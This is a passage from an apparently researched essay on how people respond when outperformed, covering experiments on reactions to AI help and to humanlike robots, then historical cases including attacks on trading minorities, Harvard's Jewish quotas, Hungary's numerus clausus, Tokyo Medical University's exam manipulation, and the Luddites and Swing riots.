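Help was more threatening when the worker had not asked for it, whether it came from ChatGPT or from Taylor, a colleague. When the worker had asked, ChatGPT's help was more threatening than Taylor's. Harari and Amir think this is because people expect to return favors to colleagues but not to ChatGPT, so asking a colleague for help does not have to mean that you are less able.

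Self-threat cannot be the whole reason people turn AI down. People found Taylor's unprompted offer about as threatening as ChatGPT's, but they were clearly more willing to accept Taylor's. Doubts about the quality of AI's work may explain part of the difference.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested the common remedy of having the software ask permission first. An imaginary PowerPoint assistant either offered to draft ideas or drafted them without asking. Workers found the offer no less threatening than the unrequested draft (2.93 and 2.84), and both more threatening than help they had requested (2.47).

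This seems to conflict with Granulo's finding that being replaced by a robot hurts a person's self-worth less than being replaced by another person. That may be because the two situations suggest different things about how a person compares with colleagues. If a company replaces all its clerks with software, no clerk has to conclude that he was worse than the others, but someone who needs ChatGPT's help with a presentation may feel that a more competent colleague would have managed alone.

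Like most experiments in this field, these used vignettes, short descriptions of situations that participants only imagine. Vignettes help isolate a cause because researchers can change one detail and keep the rest the same. But no participant had a client waiting or a manager who expected them to use the software, and the assistant popped up only once. In a real office it might pop up many times a day, and workers might stop noticing it or come to hate it. Harari and Amir measured what people said they would do, and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether self-threat reduces actual use of AI. Stated reactions may not match behavior, since Abel and Johnson's readers rated a story lower for being AI-written but paid just as much to finish it.

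### Threats to a whole group

Driverless buses can hurt a bus driver as a member of a group as well as individually. Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish a realistic threat, which is a perceived danger to a group's income, safety or power, from an identity threat, which is a perceived danger to what makes the group distinct or valued. Driverless buses pose both to bus drivers. A retired mathematician with a secure pension faces only an identity threat from AI proofs, while a driver who has always hated the job faces only a realistic one. Generous compensation might satisfy that driver but would do nothing for the mathematician.

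Both are perceived threats, and they can affect people even when they have little basis in fact. Workers who fear losing their jobs to robots tend to report more burnout and rudeness at work, even in industries where robots do not threaten jobs.

Whether an able group seems threatening depends partly on how friendly its intentions seem. Susan Fiske and her colleagues found in 2002 that people judge groups on both qualities, admiring those that seem able and friendly and envying those that seem able but unfriendly. People can cooperate for years with a group they envy and then openly attack it, as has happened repeatedly to successful minorities. If people judge AI in the same way, their reactions should depend partly on whose side they think it is on. They may find that hard to decide when a friendly chatbot belongs to a company they distrust.

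Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) ran an early test with machines in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute film, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with a robot. Some viewers saw the Geminoid HI-2, a copy of its engineer with hair, skin and clothes. Others saw NAO, which has a roughly human shape but is clearly a robot. Both robots said the same things. Some viewers heard that robots like this could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while others heard only that the robots could do these things.

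Among viewers who heard that the robots outperformed people, those who had seen the lifelike robot considered robots more threatening and supported robotics research less. Among the other viewers, the robot's appearance did not significantly affect how threatening robots seemed. In Tesser's terms, the lifelike robot was closer, so its superior performance mattered more. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the robots could not do what the film claimed and most people in 2016 knew robots only from the media.

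Much of today's AI has no face, but it can increasingly act on its own. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, studied this in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, who read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion chose its own goals. For example, when a cool breeze came in, it stopped doing calculations and began reading about wind. Others read that it did nothing unless somebody turned it on. In some versions, Corion also had feelings and enjoyed the breeze.

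In all three experiments that varied Corion's independence, people who read about the independent version saw AI in general as somewhat more harmful. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations) in the first experiment and about 0.1 standard deviations in the last and largest experiment. Giving Corion feelings made AI seem more harmful in one experiment, but the result did not replicate in two larger ones.

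Describing Corion as independent slightly increased fear but had no effect on support for banning advanced kinds of AI. Earlier research had found that describing robots as autonomous made people more willing to halt robotics research. The newer results support the link between autonomy and fear, but not the idea that increasing fear also increases support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI did tend to support them, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Perhaps the increase in fear was too small to change support, or perhaps something else, such as distrust of technology companies, makes people both fearful and supportive of bans. The choice of bans may also have mattered, since one concerned AI-enhanced humans, which have little to do with Corion. Participants were not told that Corion was better than people at anything, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about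 being outperformed.

### Redefining what is human

A group can also protect its identity by changing its idea of what makes it special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found signs of this in 2023. They first divided 20 human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as logic and language, and those people thought distinctively human, such as humor, personality and beliefs. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin teaches, about 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable traits of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

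People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, the ones they believed AI lacked, as more essential to being human than people who had read about trees did. In an account for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin add that people did not rate shared attributes such as logic as any less essential.

Newer work suggests that people sometimes do devalue what machines can do. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, reports three experiments, with 920 participants, on agency, which is roughly the capacity to think, plan and act. When participants saw robots as having more agency, they considered it less important to being human. This is close to the pianist who decides that she never cared much about the piano. The result differs from the earlier finding on whether the trait itself loses value, but in both cases the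 trait becomes less important relative to traits that machines still lack.

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, when it was natural to consider humor distinctively human. As AI improves, people may keep revising which traits they consider distinctively human, or they may get used to the resemblance and stop. But some readers value a story because a person wrote it, and no improvement in AI's ability can give a model's story that origin.

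In a survey of 296 students in Poland, those with a stronger belief in human uniqueness had more negative attitudes to AI as a coworker (Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*). The survey cannot show whether this belief makes students dislike AI or whether unease about AI leads them to insist that humans are special.

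### Whether a common rival brings people together

If machines threaten all of humanity, the differences between human groups might seem less important. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested this idea in six studies with 3,312 participants. The researchers first asked 181 people how anxious various groups made them. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. This is weak evidence, because the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers before running their main regressions. That adjustment by itself tends to make people who score high on one item appear low on others.

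In the second study by Jackson and colleagues, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that they were just a fad. Those who read that robots were taking jobs were less anxious about other human groups and objected to fewer of them as neighbors, each by about 0.22 standard deviations. Both results were barely statistically significant. There was also no neutral article, so the article about the fad might have increased prejudice instead. Later studies addressed this by using a subtler reminder of robots, which made people more accepting of outsiders as leaders and family members. In an economic simulation, thinking about robots made people divide wages more equally between their own group and others. Jackson and colleagues attribute these effects to a stronger sense of belonging to one human group.

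Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Adam Waytz and others in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. When people imagined a robot taking their job, they became more likely to say that immigrants should be the first to lose theirs. In European surveys from 2012 and 2017, each covering about 27,000 people, those who felt more threatened by robots were also less likely to give to charity or support humanitarian aid. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort in unequal* reports that exposure to highly capable robots makes people feel less in control of their lives, which makes them want clearer social rankings.

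The two sets of findings may reflect the two kinds of threat. A robot is an outsider to every human group, and thinking of it that way makes other people seem more alike. Robots also compete with people for a limited number of jobs, and someone who expects to lose her job may start trying to exclude other people from the competition. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the article in Jackson's second study was also about robots taking jobs. But that article was about jobs in general, while Waytz's participants had to imagine losing their own.

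How human the machine seems may also matter. *AI-induced dehumanization* presents evidence that when people attribute a humanlike mind to an AI with social and emotional skills, they come to see real people, particularly employees, as less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the AI had abilities no human could have, because people then saw a contrast between it and humans. A customer may therefore be a little ruder to a clerk after talking to a humanlike chatbot than after watching a machine do something no person could.

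## How societies treated newcomers who outperformed established groups

People who fear losing their jobs to robots may want to shut other people out, but they can usually do little more than say so in a survey. Princes, guilds and university presidents have had the power to act on the same feeling, and they left records. Some towns lived peacefully for centuries beside a minority that did better at trade or finance, while others robbed, expelled or murdered such minorities.

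"Outperformed" here means achieved a better measured result, such as a higher exam mark or a larger share of the loan business, and implies nothing about a group's worth. Results also depend on who makes the rules. Jews in medieval Germany dominated moneylending partly because the Church forbade Christians to charge interest, and partly because guilds shut Jews out of other trades. Attacking or excluding such groups was wrong, and explaining when it happened does not excuse it.

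### Complements and competitors

A merchant who arrives in a weaving town with buyers overseas complements the weavers, because her work makes their cloth more valuable, while a newly arrived weaver competes with them by selling the same thing. One newcomer can also help some residents and compete with others. For example, the same merchant may ruin the shopkeeper who used to buy the weavers' cloth.

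Trading minorities such as the Chinese in Indonesia and Jews in much of Europe have suffered repeated attacks, although Montesquieu thought that commerce makes people gentle. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), Saumitra Jha tried to explain why some trade keeps the peace and some does not. In Jha's model, a town contains locals and outsiders, and the outsiders can move elsewhere more easily. In each period, anyone may work, leave, or attack someone else.

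If the outsiders are competitors, a strong local who attacks one can take the victim's property and may also frighten a rival out of town. A local rival is a worse target because he has nowhere else to go and will probably stay. Jha uses this to explain why towns where outsiders compete with locals tend to see ethnic violence rather than class violence. If the outsiders are complements, an attacker who drives them away will have to pay more for whatever only they could supply.

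Usefulness protects outsiders only if locals can neither copy what makes them useful, as an apprentice can copy a craft, nor seize it, as a mob can seize machines or gold. Locals can't copy or seize contacts in foreign ports. The gains must also reach the locals. If a few traders face no competition, they can charge high prices and grow conspicuously rich, and in a bad year their neighbors may choose to take their money rather than wait for the trade it would bring.

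A toy calculation, with invented numbers, makes the argument more exact. Suppose that the incumbents gain *b* a year from the newcomers' services and lose *r* a year to their competition. They could also seize the newcomers' property once, for a gain of *S*, after which the newcomers would be gone. A gain next year is worth only a fraction *d* of the same gain today. A net gain of *b* − *r* every year is then worth (*b* − *r*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …), which equals (*b* − *r*)/(1 − *d*). Purely self-interested incumbents tolerate the newcomers as long as

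(*b* − *r*)/(1 − *d*) > *S*

| Case | *b* | *r* | *d* | Value of living together | *S* | Self-interest favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 60 | 50 | tolerance |
| Newcomers compete more | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 40 | 50 | seizure |
| Incumbents care less about the future | 10 | 4 | 0.85 | 40 | 50 | seizure |
| Incumbents copy part of the service | 7 | 4 | 0.9 | 30 | 50 | seizure |
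| Strong competition, but nothing to seize | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 40 | 0 | tolerance |

In every row the newcomers do the incumbents more good than harm, but in three of the five the incumbents still have a selfish reason to rob them. A small change from the starting point is enough to make robbery more rewarding than tolerance, which happens once *r* rises above 5 or *d* falls below 0.88. A war or a famine could easily make people impatient enough to push *d* below that level.

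The calculation leaves out the newcomers' losses, so it can only describe what might tempt the incumbents. It also treats the incumbents as one person, although the weavers may get most of *b* while the shopkeeper bears most of *r*.

### Whether useful newcomers lived in greater peace

For most of the period from the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim traders on India's coasts met all of Jha's conditions. The pilgrimage to Mecca had created the largest textile market in the world, and only Muslims could enter it, so a Hindu weaver who wanted to sell there needed a Muslim shipper. Nobody could steal or copy the pilgrimage route. But any Muslim could join it, including a recent convert, so the shippers had to compete with each other and local people got better prices. A Muslim cleric writing in 1528 found it remarkable that the rulers of the ports of Malabar, in southwest India, treated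 Muslims so well when they made up less than a tenth of the population, and he attributed this to their trade.

Jha counted Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 in 59 towns that had been medieval trading ports, about two centuries after European ships had ended Muslim traders' advantage. Around 10% of the ports had at least one riot, compared with about 40% of other towns. When Jha compared towns with similar geography and history, the ports had about a fifth as many riots. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which usually goes with more violence. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still about half as prone to riots as other towns.

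Jha tested whether the traders had simply picked friendly towns by looking at inlets where medieval ships sheltered from the Indian Ocean's storms. An inlet could make a town a port whatever its residents were like, and the towns that became ports for this reason were just as peaceful. Ports whose harbors later filled with silt were equally peaceful, so continuing trade was not the cause. Towns where the Mughal emperors had set up mints were also rich, but Hindus and Muslims there competed for the court's favor, and these towns had nearly twice the usual number of riots.

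Surat and Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles apart, illustrate the difference. Muslims make up 12% or 13% of the population in each city. Surat was a great medieval port, and its Bohras, a Muslim merchant community, went into trades that caste Hindus avoided and paid for clinics that anyone could use. In Ahmadabad, Hindu and Muslim artisans had worked for the same patrons. During the 2002 riots, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence and more than 324 deaths, while Surat was known as an "oasis of peace".

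Riots in obscure towns may have gone unreported, and many of the old ports became obscure. Jha therefore based the main comparison on 248 towns with complete data. By 1850 the Muslim shippers were no longer indispensable, so their usefulness was no longer what kept the peace. Jha credits the habits and organizations that people had built up while they needed each other, such as joint businesses and shared charities. A survey from 2005 still found more trust in the districts of the old ports.

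The German Reformation is the opposite case, in which groups whose work had been complementary began to compete. Before 1517, Jews could lend at interest, but Catholics officially could not. Luther came to tolerate this lending in practice, Calvin openly defended it, and Protestants began lending too. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, asked whether Jews in Protestant towns were then in more danger.

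The working-paper version, *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (2018), covers 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700 and records for each century whether Christians killed or expelled Jews there, which they did in 13% of cases. Killings and expulsions became rarer almost everywhere over the four centuries, but in the 1500s they became more common in cities that had turned Protestant. The risk in those cities rose by 5.2 percentage points relative to Catholic cities after the Reformation. This increase was more than six times larger in cities with some specialization in trade than in cities with none, and it appeared only where Jews had been lending money before the Reformation.

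Luther's preaching is an obvious rival explanation, because late in life he urged princes to burn synagogues and drive the Jews out. If it were the main cause, Lutheran areas should have changed most, but Becker and Pascali found a larger change in areas with Calvinist rulers, and Calvin wrote little about contemporary Jews. This evidence is helpful but imperfect, because the subjects of a Calvinist prince often remained Lutheran. The argument's weakest point is that no records show directly who took over the lending after 1517. The best substitute is a Prussian census from 1882, when Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant areas than in Catholic ones.

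### Why usefulness failed in a crisis

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. A rumor spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. In *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) studied 124 towns that had a Jewish community and for which estimates of plague deaths exist. In 58 of them, Christians massacred or expelled Jews.

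Jedwab and colleagues found that towns where the plague killed a larger share of people were less likely to persecute Jews. For every ten percentage points of additional mortality, the chance of a persecution was about nine points lower. They think that when trade and credit collapsed, the survivors needed Jewish lenders and merchants even more. Consistent with this, ten points of mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 14 points in towns with Jewish moneylending and by only six points elsewhere. In towns close to Chillon Castle, where torturers had extracted a confession of well-poisoning in September 1348, higher mortality did not lower the chance of persecution, presumably because people there were the most ready to believe the rumor.

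But towns with Jewish lenders had a higher estimated risk of persecution than towns without them unless about three-quarters of the population died, so these estimates do not show that lending made Jews safe. The estimated gap is about 60 percentage points at zero mortality and shrinks by eight points for every ten points of mortality, which leaves 28 points at a typical mortality of 40%. Towns with recorded lending may have had larger communities and better archives, which would explain part of the gap. Lenders may also have attracted resentment in ordinary times and been valued only in desperate ones.

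In Strasbourg, the treatment of Jews depended on which incumbents were in charge. The city council valued them as merchants and lenders and refused to kill them on hearsay, while guild members saw them as competitors. The council's stand angered the artisans and the nobility, and after the council was overthrown, one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community. Pope Clement VI had already pointed out that the plague was killing Jews too, but 42 of the persecutions in the data came after his statement.

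In these examples, some of the attackers competed with the newcomers. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, looked for cases in which competition could not explain the violence, and found them in the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire to which the state confined most Jews. Jews there made up about half of moneylenders and nearly nine in ten grain traders. Peasants who borrowed from them or sold them grain did not compete with them, so by Jha's reasoning those peasants should not have attacked them.

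Grosfeld and colleagues divided the Pale of Settlement into squares and recorded pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in each square for every year from 1800 to 1927. In an average year, a square had a 0.5% chance of a pogrom. A failed harvest alone did not raise the chance, and even the great famine of 1891 set off no wave of pogroms. The waves came when crops failed during political turmoil, such as a revolution or the months after the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881. A local crop failure at such a time raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points.

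When crops failed during turmoil and grain prices were high, the added risk of a pogrom depended heavily on how many local lenders and grain traders were Jewish. In a grid square with no Jewish lenders and the fewest Jewish grain traders in the data, the added risk was zero. If all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish, the chance of a pogrom rose to 12.5%.

Their explanation is that in normal years, lenders postponed or forgave debts after a bad harvest because they wanted the peasants' business the next year, and the peasants wanted their credit. In a revolution, nobody could promise anything about the next year, so lenders demanded immediate repayment from peasants who had no money, and the long relationship ended in violence. In the toy calculation, *d* collapsed while *b* and *r* did not change.

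Economists cannot assign lenders to villages at random, so they cannot rule out that Jews became lenders where their neighbors already hated them most. Grosfeld and colleagues looked at violence before 1800 and concluded that this was unlikely. Even if they are right, crop failures and debts explain only when and where the violence happened, not why a mob that wanted to escape its debts also attacked people it owed nothing.

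### How Harvard kept out students who passed its exams

A university has a limited number of places and can refuse them to applicants. In the early 1900s Harvard admitted boys who passed its entrance examinations and could pay. More and more of them were the sons of Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe, mostly from public high schools in East Coast cities.

Sources disagree on the Jewish share of Harvard's students, but the best estimate is 7% in 1900, 21.5% in 1922 and a little over 27% in 1925. The news agency JTA gives the first two figures, and The Harvard Crimson's *'The White Man's College'* (2023) also gives 21.5% for the school year 1921–22, when Jews were about 3.5% of Americans. *'Lesser Breeds'*, a chapter on Harvard's history, gives a looser estimate of 20 to 25%. The Center for Jewish History's *Between Antisemitism and Activism* gives 27% for 1922, but the date is probably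 wrong. Jewish World Review, which relies on the sociologist Jerome Karabel's history of admissions at Harvard, Yale and Princeton, has the share passing 27% only in 1925.

Harvard's own figures showed that its Jewish students outperformed gentiles by large margins, according to Jewish World Review's account of Karabel's book. Karabel remarks that if Harvard had wanted to raise its academic level, it would have admitted more Jewish students.

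Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, compared the university to a summer hotel that admits Jews and fails, not because they behave badly, but "because they drive away the Gentiles". He meant the sons of rich Protestant families, who were likely to run the country and give money to Harvard. In a passage quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, Lowell also argued that antisemitism among the students was growing with the number of Jews, so a limit would be good for the Jews themselves. His argument implied that Jewish applicants should be turned away because other students might dislike them. This is a good example of an identity threat, since hardly anyone at Harvard stood to lose income.

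To limit the number of Jewish students, Harvard first had to identify them. Starting in 1922, its application form asked about race, the mother's maiden name, the father's birthplace, and whether the family had ever changed its name. Officials classified students as J1, J2 or J3, meaning certainly, probably or possibly Jewish. One Harvard committee voted unanimously that there was a "Jewish problem."

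Lowell's first remedy was an open quota on Jewish students. Most accounts put the proposed maximum at 15%, although *'Lesser Breeds'* gives 12%. The proposal leaked, newspapers and politicians protested, and in 1923 a faculty committee rejected it. The committee suggested instead that Harvard admit boys from the top seventh of their high school class without an examination. This would bring in more students from the South and West, where few Jews lived, but the Jewish share kept rising.

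Harvard limited Jewish enrollment by combining two measures that did not mention Jews. It capped the entering class at 1,000, so passing the examination no longer guaranteed a place and Harvard had to choose among qualified applicants. It also told the people making those choices to consider "character", which they judged from letters of recommendation, interviews and, before long, a photograph required of every applicant. The Crimson connects the preference for sons of graduates to the same effort. That preference rarely helped applicants such as a tailor's son from Boston.

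Judging applicants on character instead of exam scores made it easier to exclude people quietly. A boy who scored 85 could complain if the college took a boy who scored 70, but he could not show that he was manlier or better company. Officials also did not have to reject every Jewish applicant, since admitting some made the rejections look like individual decisions.

By 1933, the Jewish share had fallen to around 10%, according to the Center for Jewish History. Some historians put it nearer 15%, which would still be a sharp fall. At Columbia, the share had fallen further, from 40% around 1914 to less than 15% a decade later.

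Harvard never formally repealed its limits on Jewish admissions. They faded after the Second World War, when open antisemitism had become disreputable and New York and other states had begun to ban discrimination in admissions. During the 1950s the Jewish share of students returned to roughly a quarter. Harvard kept the interviews, recommendation letters and preference for graduates' children. These practices spread to most selective American colleges, where many people now regard them as the natural way to choose students.

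### A public law in Hungary and a secret formula in Tokyo

In September 1920, Hungary's parliament openly imposed the kind of quota that Lowell could not. The law, known as the *numerus clausus* ("closed number"), limited each "race and nationality" to a share of new university students no larger than its share of the population. The text did not mention Jews, but an accompanying decree counted them as a separate nationality, and they were the only group far over the limit, with about 6% of the population and close to 30% of the students before the war. The law also required students to be loyal to the nation and morally reliable, which gave admissions committees the same freedom as Harvard's "character" criterion.

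Hungary had just lost a war and two-thirds of its territory, and educated refugees from the lost regions were looking for work in what remained. University places were highly valued, and established groups had little patience for competition. The Jewish share of students fell to about one in ten during the 1920s. Many of the students the universities rejected went to study in Vienna, Prague or Berlin, and some of the most gifted never returned.

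Jewish organizations abroad complained to the League of Nations, which had a duty to protect minorities, and in 1928 Hungary amended the law. Universities now had to consider the occupation of an applicant's father and favor the children of civil servants, soldiers and farmers. Few Jews held such positions, so the Jewish share of students hardly recovered. Like Harvard, Hungary had replaced an open quota with a proxy. From 1938 it returned to open quotas and extended them beyond universities to the professions and business. In 1944, after Germany occupied the country, Hungarian officials helped deport more than 430,000 Jews in about eight weeks, most of them to Auschwitz. The law of 1920 had established that the state could treat citizens differently for being Jewish, though it did not make the deportations inevitable.

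In August 2018 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* revealed that Tokyo Medical University had been lowering women's entrance exam results, and investigators traced the practice back to at least 2006. In the 2018 exam, the university multiplied every applicant's essay mark by 0.8, then added 20 points for men who had failed the exam no more than twice and 10 for men who had failed it three times. It added nothing for men who had failed more than three times or any women. A woman whose essay earned 80 out of 100 therefore ended up with 64, the same mark as a man who had earned 55 and failed the exam no more than twice.

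The university feared that women would leave medicine when they had children and that its hospitals would run short of doctors. The concern had some basis, since long hours do drive some women out of Japanese hospitals. But the university could have changed the hours, and if it believed in its reasons, it could have announced the rule and defended it. Juntendo University, one of several other medical schools that had also treated women unfairly, gave a stranger explanation for setting women a higher bar. It said young women were more mature and communicated better than young men, which gave them an unfair advantage in interviews. The school was correcting for women's better performance on a criterion it had chosen itself.

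The Japanese practice ended within months of its exposure. Tokyo Medical University apologized and offered places to some of the people it had rejected. In 2018 it admitted about 3% of female applicants and 9% of male applicants. In 2019, with honest marking, the rates were almost equal. By 2021 women were passing the entrance exams of Japan's medical schools at a slightly higher rate than men. In 2022 a court ordered the university to pay 27 women a total of about 18 million yen, then roughly $130,000, or an average of less than $5,000 each.

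Institutions sometimes have good reasons to change their selection criteria. Doctors need more than high marks in chemistry, and a medical school that starts testing how applicants talk to patients may be correcting a real mistake. A change is more suspicious when it comes just after an unwelcome group has begun to succeed, when nobody can explain how the new quality helps with the work, or when the institution hides the change. Conferences and prize committees faced a similar question in 2026 when they rewrote their rules for work done with AI.

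### The dispute over Asian American applicants

Many people believe that Harvard later did to Asian Americans what it had done to Jews. The Forward's *Jews were once kept out of Harvard and Yale. Now Asians are* urges American Jews to support Asian American applicants. Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014, and the 2018 trial revealed a good deal about how the university chose its students.

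Harvard's staff gave each applicant several ratings. Asian Americans had the highest academic ratings on average and strong ratings for extracurricular activities. They did worse than white applicants on the "personal" rating, which covered qualities such as kindness, courage and likability. This resembles the way Harvard used "character" to limit Jewish admissions in the 1920s. Harvard pointed out that Asian Americans were over a fifth of the students it admitted, several times their share of the population. That is a weak defense, because the 15% cap on Jewish students that Lowell proposed would also have been several times the Jewish share of the population.

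Harvard's defenders had better arguments for distinguishing its modern admissions policy from Lowell's. Lowell had said in writing that he wanted fewer Jews, and the lawyers found no such statement about Asian Americans. Lowell's policy also protected the sons of the established elite, while the modern use of race was meant to help Black and Hispanic students, whom Harvard had long neglected, though an applicant who loses a place may not care who benefits. There were two separate complaints against Harvard. The first, which Harvard acknowledged, was that it favored other minorities. The second was that it held Asian Americans to a higher standard than *white* applicants, and the parallel with the Jewish quotas depends mainly on this complaint.

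Two economists disagreed in court about whether Harvard penalized Asian American applicants, mostly because they differed on which applicants to include and whether to adjust for the personal rating, the score Harvard's staff gave each applicant's personality. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, left out recruited athletes and the children of graduates and donors, did not adjust for the rating, and found a clear penalty. David Card, for Harvard, included those applicants, adjusted for the rating, and found no penalty that he could distinguish from chance. Adjusting for the rating hides bias if the rating is itself biased, but leaving it out makes a fair process look unfair if the rating reflects something real, such as what teachers wrote in their letters. Admissions statistics cannot settle whether the staff rated personalities fairly, because there is no independent measure of likability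 to check their ratings against.

The trial judge ruled for Harvard in 2019, finding no intentional discrimination but acknowledging that some officials might have had slight unconscious biases. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions. Kampeas, in *Jewish quotas were at the heart of Supreme Court affirmative action ruling*, connects that decision with Lowell's proposal of a century before. The majority did not decide whether Harvard had deliberately discriminated against Asian Americans.

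The classes admitted since then lend some support to each side. Asian Americans made up 37% of the students who entered in 2023, the last class admitted under the old rules, 37% in 2024, and 41% in 2025. Some of the increase may come from changes in who applied or who was willing to state a race. Harvard still considers personal qualities and prefers the children of its graduates.

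## How workers resisted machines that took over their skills

Harvard could keep students out because it controlled admissions. A weaver who loses work to a power loom controls neither the loom nor the mill, so to resist, she has to persuade, bargain with or frighten the owner. Many workers in her position have instead taken worse jobs. A few groups fought hard enough to change laws or contracts, or to make governments send troops into their towns.

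### What turns lost work into organized resistance

People resist more when each of them has a lot to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine costs each of 500 workers $10,000 a year and saves each of two million customers $5. Together the customers gain twice as much as the workers lose, but some workers may risk prison to stop the machine, while no customer will give up an afternoon to defend a $5 saving.

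Workers are less likely to risk protesting if there is similar work nearby. The economist Albert Hirschman described this as a choice between leaving ("exit") and staying to protest ("voice"). Protest also requires organization, which is much easier for workers who share a trade and live in the same villages, because they can plan together and trust their neighbors not to inform on them. The state may then regulate the machine, leave the two sides to settle the matter, or send soldiers. Its choice often affects how a revolt ends more than whether one begins.

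### The Luddites

The Luddites, whose name now refers to anyone who dislikes technology, were skilled English textile workers who attacked certain machines between 1811 and 1816, often leaving others in the same workshop alone. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed a knitting frame. Randall's *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006) describes three regional Luddite movements with different grievances.

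| Region | Workers | Main target | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and nearby counties | framework knitters, who made stockings | wide knitting frames | produced flat cloth that people could cut and sew into cheap stockings |
| Yorkshire | croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with heavy hand shears | shearing frames | mechanized the trimming |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | cotton weavers who worked at home | steam-powered looms | wove coarse cotton cloth in factories |

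The timing was terrible for all of them. War had closed foreign markets, and two bad harvests had pushed up the price of food.

The Nottinghamshire knitters earned their living on knitting frames and did not object to the machines themselves. Most rented their frames and worked for hosiers, merchants who paid by the piece. They wanted the old piece rates, stockings knitted to shape instead of cut from cloth, and limits on the use of untrained workers. In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold pulled a part called the jack-wire out of the offending frames, which stopped the machines without ruining them. The hosiers would not compromise, and on March 11 a crowd broke 50 frames.

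Negotiation and violence then alternated for a year. The hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, but the agreement broke down in the autumn. In November, attackers broke into one hosier's house and smashed every wide frame but spared the standard ones. The attacks subsided when hosiers again offered better terms, then resumed once it was clear that many employers would ignore the deal. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, and strikes were hard to organize among workers in scattered villages.

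In Yorkshire the croppers were fighting the shearing frame itself because it threatened to abolish their trade. By early April 1812, most owners of small workshops had taken down their frames or seen them smashed. William Cartwright, who owned a large mill at Rawfolds, had fortified it and kept soldiers there at night. When a large party attacked the mill that month, the defenders fatally wounded two of the attackers. Later in April, Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, where attacks on factories mixed with food riots, a crowd burned down a mill containing about 170 steam looms.

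Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death. The previous maximum was 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. In his first Lords speech, on February 27, 1812, the poet Lord Byron blamed the violence on hunger and asked for an inquiry before any new hangings, according to Hansard. The Lord Chancellor replied that better machinery was to the workers' advantage and that they had misunderstood their own interests. The bill became law within weeks. Knitters then collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a law to regulate their trade, but the Lords rejected the bill in July.

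By May 1812 the government had about 13,000 regular troops in the regions of Luddite unrest, and local militia may have brought the total to 35,000. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. But Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' letters, also credits the end of the trade restrictions, cheaper food and some wage concessions with helping to stop the revolt, which is a reason to doubt that machines alone had caused it.

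The last famous raid came in 1816, when a gang wrecked more than 50 machines at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough. The University of Nottingham notes that such attacks on lace machines were rare and that this one seems to have followed a wage cut. Heathcoat moved production to Devon, so Loughborough lost the jobs.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Luddites faced war, hunger and new machines at the same time, so their revolt cannot show how much the machines mattered. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of machines in a later and larger revolt. Starting in August 1830, English farm laborers burned property, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents, many in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing.

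Farm laborers hated the thresher, which separates grain from its husks, more than any other machine. They had done this work by hand through the winter, and it provided up to half of their income in those months. A horse-powered thresher increased output per worker about fivefold and a water-powered one about tenfold, and women and boys could operate the machines. Threshers benefited the farmers who owned them but competed with the men who threshed by hand.

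Because no register of threshing machines existed, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was for sale. They added the machines listed in official farming surveys and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. At least one riot took place in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded thresher and in 13.6% of the others.

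This comparison could understate the effect of threshers on riots, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying one. It could also overstate the effect if the parishes differed in some other way that encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, which affected how common threshers were for reasons unrelated to how angry the laborers already were. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine at the time, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many threshers as parishes with no heavy soil, and they had fewer riots. Before 1830, when threshers were less widespread, soil type had made no clear difference to unrest.

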